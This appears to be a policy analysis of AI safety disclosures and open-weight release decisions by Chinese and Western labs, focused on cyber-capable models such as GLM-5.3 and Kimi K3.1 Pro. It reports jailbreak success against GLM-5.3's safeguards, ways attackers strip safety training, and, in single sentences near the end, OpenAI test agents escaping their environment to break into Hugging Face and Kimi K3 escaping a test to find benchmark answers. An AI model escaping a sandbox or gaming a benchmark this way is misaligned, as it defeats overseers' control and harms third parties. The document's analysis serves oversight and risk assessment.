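DeepSeek has published more about safety than the table shows, but the additional material covers an older model, R1. The R1 paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after the model's release, with a safety evaluation in the supplementary material. DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbreak could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning could make such plans more workable. It also warned that people could fine-tune a public model to weaken its protections.

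DeepSeek tested R1 on public and in-house safety benchmarks, in several languages and against jailbreaks. It rated the model's own safety as moderate, comparable to that of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and much better when combined with a separate risk control system. The higher rating applies to DeepSeek's service and others with a similar system, but not to users who run the model weights without one.

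The R1 evaluation is candid, but it mainly covers how safely the model responds to harmful requests and sets no capability threshold. The company doesn't seem to publish such evaluations routinely, since the institute found no comparable disclosure for V4.

Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, illustrates the more demanding approach. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed the model for help with known weapons. Other tests covered virology, evading the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and designing biological sequences. Anthropic tested several versions, including one trained without the usual refusals. The experts found the model good at synthesising published research, weak at novel work, and overconfident about whether procedures would succeed.

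Given these results, Anthropic could not be confident that the model was below its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, so it required stronger protections. It judged that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. Outsiders may disagree with either judgement, but they can see how Anthropic got from the tests to the safeguards.

Opus 4.7 solved 96% of a set of CyBench cyber challenges on the first attempt. Anthropic acknowledged that such challenges had become too easy to be informative, and added a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser and a simulated network attack run by UK AISI. It also experimented with training the model to be less capable at hacking, which would still offer protection if someone published or stole the weights.

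The best Western disclosures also have serious gaps. The Future of Life Institute says no company ran trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. It does credit Google with preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial, possibly of an earlier model. Google modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, although it described the changes. OpenAI completed its external testing only after broad internal use. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

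### The AI Safety Index

The institute's index is the most detailed outside rating that includes Chinese companies. Seven experts, including Yi Zeng from China, reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. They graded each company in each area they assessed, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score out of 4.3.

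| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The overall scores are a poor guide to catastrophic misuse because they also reflect topics such as watermarking, whistleblower policies and military contracts. The risk assessment column is more relevant because it covers dangerous-capability tests, outside testing and trials with people. All three Chinese companies and Mistral failed it. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, which covers safety benchmarks and known incidents. The Chinese companies are therefore weakest where the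 grade depends on publishing evidence about dangerous abilities.

The previous edition (2025) of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* put Meta and xAI in the same lower tier as the three Chinese companies. Meta has since moved up after publishing a more detailed framework and more evaluations. A Chinese developer could presumably raise its grade the same way, though some of the improvement might come from disclosing work it already did.

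The main objection to the index is that it treats secrecy as neglect. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and can't verify what companies tell it. Z.ai answered its survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit for that as well as for anything it might have disclosed.

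Another objection is that Chinese companies answer to regulators more than to the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) describes a Chinese rule that requires providers of generative AI to promptly stop any illegal output or misuse that they detect and to report it to the authorities. A company that complies may have a good record that outsiders can't see. For this reason, the institute now gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese law, and it says the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect that regulatory environment.

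This objection is much weaker for weapons. The institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks or sets out how to assess them. A draft Shanghai standard mentions biological and chemical weapons among the dangers of large models, but its more specific testing requirement covers only help with cyberattacks. Chinese companies may have given the authorities test results on pathogens, but no known national rule required it.

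### The weaknesses of Western frameworks

Even companies that had published frameworks were rated poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve published policies on 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

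All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for steps as important as pausing development, often without specifying who would make the final decision. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

SaferAI's standard is demanding because it comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop their practices. Some of the same researchers wrote both the standard and the study. The scores measure whether a commitment exists on paper, not whether the company keeps it. The AI Safety Index isn't independent of these scores, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess frameworks.

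The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic had committed to pausing but now promises only to consider it, depending on what competitors do. Western developers remain well ahead of Chinese ones in publishing tests and thresholds, but their lead in committing to pause is smaller than their 2025 policies suggest.

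These failings don't excuse the Chinese companies. Outsiders can cite even a vague framework when a company breaks it, and they can notice when the company weakens it. DeepSeek never published any thresholds for biological weapons, so nobody can show that it has weakened them.

### Reliance on Concordia AI

Much of the English-language evidence on Chinese AI safety comes from Concordia AI, which has a stake in the subject because it co-wrote the Shanghai framework and the open-weight companion. Its work with Z.ai and CAICT gives it unusually good access but also a reason to stay on good terms with them.

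In the AIIA disclosures, 18 companies reported to CAICT, which had asked for details of their safety teams and test datasets. Their response partly supports Concordia AI's view that the request was a sign of "serious implementation intentions". But CAICT's own account, in Chinese, shows that the results were thin and gives no indication that they addressed weapons.

Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), was more optimistic than Concordia AI about the Seoul and Chinese pledges, presenting them as evidence of a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers.

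Singer also co-wrote the AI Frontiers article, the main study of CnAISDA, and the analysis of the 2025 TC260 framework. Two English-language sources that seem to confirm each other may therefore both depend on Concordia AI or on Singer. The best checks are documents that neither wrote, such as CAICT's Chinese-language reports and the developers' own model cards.

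## How Chinese companies released models with strong cyber abilities

In the second half of 2026, two Chinese companies each changed how they released a model because of its strong hacking abilities. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August, and Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Pledges don't seem to explain either decision. Z.ai had promised in Seoul to set thresholds but apparently hadn't published any, and Moonshot was not among the original signers of either the Seoul pledge or the Chinese one.

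### GLM-5.3 and its scores

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August. It planned to use the two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

Z.ai only partly intended to make GLM-5.3 this good at hacking. The model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out in June, and all of its improvement comes from post-training, when a developer has a model practise tasks and rewards success. In its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai describes the cyber ability as "emergent" and writes that it "developed faster than we expected". But Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity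 Gains* offers the plausible explanation that Z.ai wanted a model that could find flaws, and that the same training also made it much better at exploiting them.

Z.ai published these scores on its own page:

| Model | CyberGym (%) | ExploitBench (%) | ExploitGym (tasks solved out of 869, in 2 hours / 6 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | 54.4 | 105 / 130 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2 | 24.4 | 29 / 39 |
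| Kimi K3 | 80.0 | 32.2 | 36 / 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1 | 40.0 | 80 / 120 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8 | 78.0 | 181 / 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 76.5 | 216 / 293 |

GLM-5.3 came first on CyberGym, the test of finding flaws, but its lead over Fable 5 is less than one point on a single run through 1,507 tasks, which could easily be chance. The other two benchmarks test whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, and there GLM-5.3 is well behind the best American models. (Z.ai labels the Anthropic column "Fable 5", while some press reports attribute the same scores to Mythos 5.)

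The ExploitGym comparison also depends on speed. Z.ai converted each model's output into hours using its typical speed, 115 tokens (word fragments) per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3 could write about as much in two hours as Kimi K3 could in six. At roughly equal output, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 70, a clear lead but a smaller one than the six-hour figures suggest.

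### What the safety review involved

Outsiders know little about the review. Z.ai added safeguards to reject malicious requests while allowing legitimate defensive testing, and reserved sensitive exploit features for vetted partners, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The model card gives detailed benchmark settings but no results from the review, and it doesn't mention any result that would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private.

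ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names organisations that tried GLM-5.3 on real software, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security companies Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together with Z.ai, they found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Some of these organisations may also have taken part in the safety review, but the bug search shows how useful the model is to defenders, not whether its safeguards would hold against an attacker.

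A few user complaints are weak evidence that Z.ai made *GLM-5.3* more cautious. In the model's discussion section on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, one user started a thread titled "More refusals than 5.2" and another complained that the model was "Safety Maxxed to oblivion".

The delay also applied only to the weights. Before Z.ai released them, people could use GLM-5.3 through the company's subscriptions, which started at $18 a month, and developers could pay for API access. This was a reasonable way to stage the release, since Z.ai could still monitor and ban those customers.

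### GLM-5.3-Flash came out without a delay

Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, without a comparable delay. Users of the model marketplace OpenRouter had already been trying it under the name Ox Alpha. While the larger model's weights were still under review, Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash and released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute it.

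Flash has 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for the full model, so it needs less hardware and is more practical for an attacker with a modest budget. Anthropic later found that Flash could build a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), an automated French summary of a report by The Decoder.

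Z.ai may have tested Flash, the smaller model, and decided that it was weak enough to release. If so, it could easily have published Flash's scores on the exploit benchmarks next to the larger model's, but the model card for GLM-5.3 has no column for Flash. A developer using a capability threshold would have applied it to both models. Z.ai treated them differently, so it seems more likely to have made a judgement about its flagship than to have applied a rule.

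### After the weights came out

CAISI published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 17 September and Anthropic published its own on 29 September, both too late to affect the model's release. CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards".

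Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose release it had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview at building exploits. According to *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026), GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410.

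Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers think open models are dangerous, but Z.ai's own figures also suggest that GLM-5.3 has strong cyber abilities. Z.ai reported that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. According to AsiaOne, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, but this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

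The AI commentator Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights were released. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of publicly attributed attacks counts against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time. An attacker who runs a model privately also leaves no record with its developer, so investigators might not learn which model the attacker used.

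### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The company said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The company noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting flaws as it received more training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced this partly to security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between a model's first general training and its final tuning. The other source was security exercises among the tasks for which the model earned rewards. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose,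 but the inclusion of these exercises shows that the improvement wasn't entirely accidental.

Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run attacker-chosen code with the software's usual defences switched on.

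| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |

The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is unusually informative because developers rarely show a safeguard's benefits or drawbacks. Here the effect was small. The released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3, although its failure rate over three attempts was 19%, double the other version's 9.5%. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, four or five attempts with the released model would match three with the other version. This is only a rough guide because real tasks vary in difficulty, but an attacker could clearly make up much of the difference by trying more times.

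### What removing the data protects against

Unlike refusals, removing training data still works once a model's weights are public. This makes it a better safeguard for an open model than anything Z.ai is known to have added to GLM-5.3.

Moonshot's version still leaves several gaps. Kimi K3 finished its initial training before the company made these cuts, so K3.1 Pro probably inherited whatever K3 knew about hacking. Writing an exploit also requires general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. A well-funded attacker could recover some of the lost ability by training the public weights on security exercises. A less ambitious attacker could give the model a description of a known flaw to work from.

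The cuts also affect defenders who test their own networks. Moonshot argues that open models help people check old code that rarely gets a security review, and that the ability should spread gradually.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot said it reduced the model's hacking skills because it didn't want an open model to push the limits of what freely available models can do. The reduction may have achieved that narrow aim. On Moonshot's test, the original version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, while the released version scored below it. Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Outsiders can't check either comparison because the test is Moonshot's own.

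Moonshot's method has a partial precedent in Chinese state guidance. Since 2024, TC260 has advised developers to keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training, but that advice does not cover hacking. Anthropic had tried something closer to Moonshot's method when it experimented with making Claude Opus 4.7 less capable at cyber tasks. The method therefore resembles Western practice more than the Chinese guidance, although Moonshot could have arrived at it independently.

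### The open-weight companion's lower thresholds

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published the most detailed Chinese advice on decisions like these, as a companion to the Shanghai framework. It applies to open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of frontier models. It covers misuse and accidents but not loss of control, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk.

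They argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, partly because publishing the weights removes the controls that make a risky ability tolerable in a closed model.

The other part concerns who can use the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user:

- ordinary users, who run the model as they find it and copy published jailbreaks
- skilled developers, who can retrain it with freely available tools on a single machine
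- professional teams, who can retrain it fully and build software around it
- well-resourced actors, with money, data and computers comparable to the developer's

A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, and an ordinary user can then download that version without special skill. A developer that sets its threshold with only amateurs in mind will therefore underestimate what amateurs can do.

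Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the threshold should be. They allow it to rise again if society gets better at withstanding attacks, for example because companies have fixed their software or DNA suppliers screen their orders. They say a model crosses the threshold when its setting, likely attackers and abilities together create more risk than society can absorb.

That makes sense for a country with good defences, but the weights reach every country on the same day. A developer that judged resilience by China's banks or America's cloud companies could overlook a hospital elsewhere that hasn't updated its computers for years. Tse and colleagues refer to "the receiving society" but don't explain which society's resilience should set the limit.

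### Testing the worst case and the added risk

Testing an open model only by prompting it shows the minimum an attacker could get from it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to attack their own models before releasing them. Developers would retrain a model on harmful material, edit its weights or alter its internal signals, then measure the most dangerous version they could produce. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2025, tuning open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and comparing the results with other open and closed models.

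This test matters because an attacker can undo safety training with a small number of harmful examples, and can even prompt the model to write them. Some methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge failed after researchers retrained it on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tse and colleagues regard filtering harmful content out of a model's initial training data as one of the most durable defences, but filtering doesn't help if the attacker supplies the missing information later.

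The companion also bases the level of testing on how much risk a release adds to what people can already do with other models. A release that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one that matches them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs only lighter checks. Developers should also retest after any material change to training, even if the underlying model stays the same. Under that rule, Z.ai couldn't have relied on old tests of GLM-5.2 when it released GLM-5.3.

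The lower thresholds make an open release harder to justify, while the added-risk test can excuse one on the grounds that a closed model is already as capable. But a closed model with filters and account checks doesn't offer an attacker the same help as a free copy without them. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking whether the same help is already cheap and accessible. On that reading, a model that only vetted defenders can use should not count as an existing alternative.

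### Release rules by zone

The companion keeps the Shanghai framework's three zones but changes what a developer should do in each.

| Zone | What to do with the weights |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish them in full, provided that the risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously retrained versions |
| Yellow | Restrict or stage the release, for example with access for vetted researchers or a hosted service while the developer considers publishing the weights |
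| Red | Suspend or postpone the release until a new evaluation |

If a developer discovers after release that a model belongs in the red zone, it needs help from others, such as the sites that host copies of the model. TC260 likewise advises developers and open-source communities to work together on prohibited uses and risk warnings for users.

The companion does not say what has to change before a developer following the yellow rule moves to the last stage of a staged release. That stage normally gives everyone the weights, so the restrictions that made the risk tolerable no longer apply. The most sensible reading is that the model should first qualify for the green zone, either because the developer has reduced its dangerous abilities or because society has become better prepared. Otherwise, a developer could satisfy the yellow rule by waiting any length of time and then publishing the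 same model.

### The rules applied to GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 falls within the companion's scope because it scored as well as the best closed models at finding flaws. Hugging Face recorded about 410,000 downloads of the model in a month and listed 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones, so the developer has to assume that all four kinds of user will have it. The full model is too large for an ordinary home computer, which limits amateurs somewhat, but they could rent a server or use Flash.

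The next step is to measure the model's ability in the worst case. Z.ai hasn't published a test of a deliberately modified GLM-5.3, so the available scores probably understate what an attacker could get from it. GLM-5.3 still more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench and completed some of Irregular's multi-stage attacks. These results seem to justify an early warning about cyber offence. The model's many failures weaken the case that it has reached the red zone, though a worst-case test might have changed that.

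How much risk GLM-5.3 added depends on which models it is compared with. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were better at building exploits, but Anthropic and OpenAI controlled access to them. Among open models, Kimi K3 had scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, far below GLM-5.3's 54.4%. Before GLM-5.3's release, UK AISI had found that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. GLM-5.3 therefore gave attackers without access to a restricted model a substantially better model than they had before.

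The best argument in Z.ai's favor is that society was prepared. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws since April, and Z.ai's partners had found thousands more. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until developers fix it and users install the fix. Two weeks is very little time to do both, unless Z.ai had reported most of the flaws much earlier.

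This evidence puts GLM-5.3 in the yellow zone. Z.ai first gave security partners access and then offered a hosted service, which fits the companion's advice well. It published the weights two weeks later, which fits the advice only if the review showed that even a modified version posed an acceptable risk. Z.ai hasn't published such a finding, and one is unlikely because Anthropic got past the safeguards.

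Tse and colleagues nevertheless present the release as an example of good practice. They write that Z.ai published the full weights "only once safety evaluations and release preparations were complete". Their source is a Z.ai post from 14 August, two weeks before the weights came out. That post can show what Z.ai planned, but not whether it completed the evaluations or what they found. The companion came later, so Z.ai didn't break a rule it had already accepted. Its next model release will be a better test of whether it follows that rule.

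### How Western companies handled similar models

Anthropic faced a comparable decision in April 2026 with Mythos Preview. It judged that the model could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help, and that other developers would eventually have equally capable models. It therefore gave access only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

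| Model | Precaution before release | Who can use the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Access for selected defenders only | People the company admits, for as long as it chooses |
| GLM-5.3 | Two-week delay for the weights, with security partners first | Anyone who can run the weights |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | No comparable delay | Anyone who can run the weights |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Less cyber material in later training | Anyone who can run the weights |

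GLM-5.3 was about as good at building exploits in August as Mythos Preview had been in April. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, while Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 away. The circumstances differed, because by August defenders had had a four-month head start and stronger closed models were in use. Still, the companies' decisions differed much more than their shared vocabulary of thresholds and staged access suggests.

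Some of that gap is between open and closed developers rather than between China and the West. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their models that are most capable of exploits. They can do this indefinitely because they sell access and keep the weights. A company committed to open weights can delay a release or weaken the model, but it can't check the identity of everyone who downloads a copy. No Western open-weight developer had a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, so no Western decision about an open release is comparable to Z.ai's.

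Anthropic's critics can fairly object that restricting access can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in involving OpenAI's models, safeguards prevented leading American models from helping, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Z.ai summed up this argument in a slogan about the need for an "open shield". The Hugging Face case supports open models for defence, but it doesn't show that defenders needed GLM-5.3's stronger attack skills within two weeks. They could have used GLM-5.3 through a hosted service while Z.ai continued its review.

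OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 on 17 August by warning that open models this good at cyber would make the threat much worse. Both he and Anthropic have a commercial interest in that view. OpenAI's own test agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face after escaping from their ExploitGym environment, so keeping a model closed had not prevented an accident.

### Caution or publicity

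Z.ai had good commercial reasons to announce that its model was dangerous. Warning about a model's hacking ability also advertises the company's technical skill, and Z.ai published its benchmark scores the same day. It launched a public ledger of the flaws it had found, and its co-founder Tang Jie promoted the model as "ready for cyber defense", according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Z.ai also needed good news. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, called its commercial position "completely unsustainable", and its shares fell nearly 4% on the day of the announcement.

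The fall in the share price doesn't show that the company acted from caution, since investors could have disliked the model's running costs as much as the delay. The company also gave up little by waiting two weeks, especially since paying customers were already using the model. It could have done the same if it only wanted attention.

However, attention alone doesn't explain why Z.ai tied the delay to the weights. Its rivals had usually published open models without giving any such reason. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights before. Concordia AI later wrote the companion with Z.ai, so Wagner is not a detached observer, but a single earlier example would disprove his claim.

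Moonshot's decision is better evidence of caution, because it permanently gave up some ability and gave customers the weaker model. A company that wanted only to impress people would have released the version that scored 90.5%. Moonshot still got some of the benefit of that version by publishing its score, and it kept the general coding ability that most customers pay for, so the decision probably didn't cost it much money.

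Both companies also had reason to worry about governments. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Moonshot was under particular pressure because the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. In China, TC260 published its warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks roughly five weeks before Moonshot's announcement. That warning and the criticism of GLM-5.3 in September could both have influenced Moonshot.

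These motives are compatible, and a company that acts partly to please regulators can still reduce the risk. Both developers most likely took cyber misuse seriously enough to make small sacrifices. Neither decision shows that they would make a large one, such as keeping a flagship model's weights private after rivals had published theirs.

### Biological and chemical misuse

Both decisions were about hacking. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot cited biological or chemical weapons as a reason for the delay or the data removal, and Moonshot's published comparison covers only cyber exploits. If Wagner is right that Z.ai's delay was the first of its kind, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release over biological or chemical misuse before August 2026. A company could still have removed dangerous biology data or postponed a model without announcing it.

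Western developers have acted on these risks more visibly. In 2025, for example, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards. The sources reviewed here contain no record of a comparable public decision by a Chinese developer, although the companion document Z.ai co-wrote covers biological and chemical red lines.

One reason may be that cyber ability is easier to measure than help with a biological or chemical weapon. Z.ai and Moonshot also had a commercial reason to measure it, because customers want models that can write and check code, and the results made the danger easy to see. Few customers ask for help with pathogens, so a developer has to look for that danger deliberately. Moonshot could apply the same method to biology by removing hazardous material from the training data before a model's first training, when Tse and colleagues think filtering works best.
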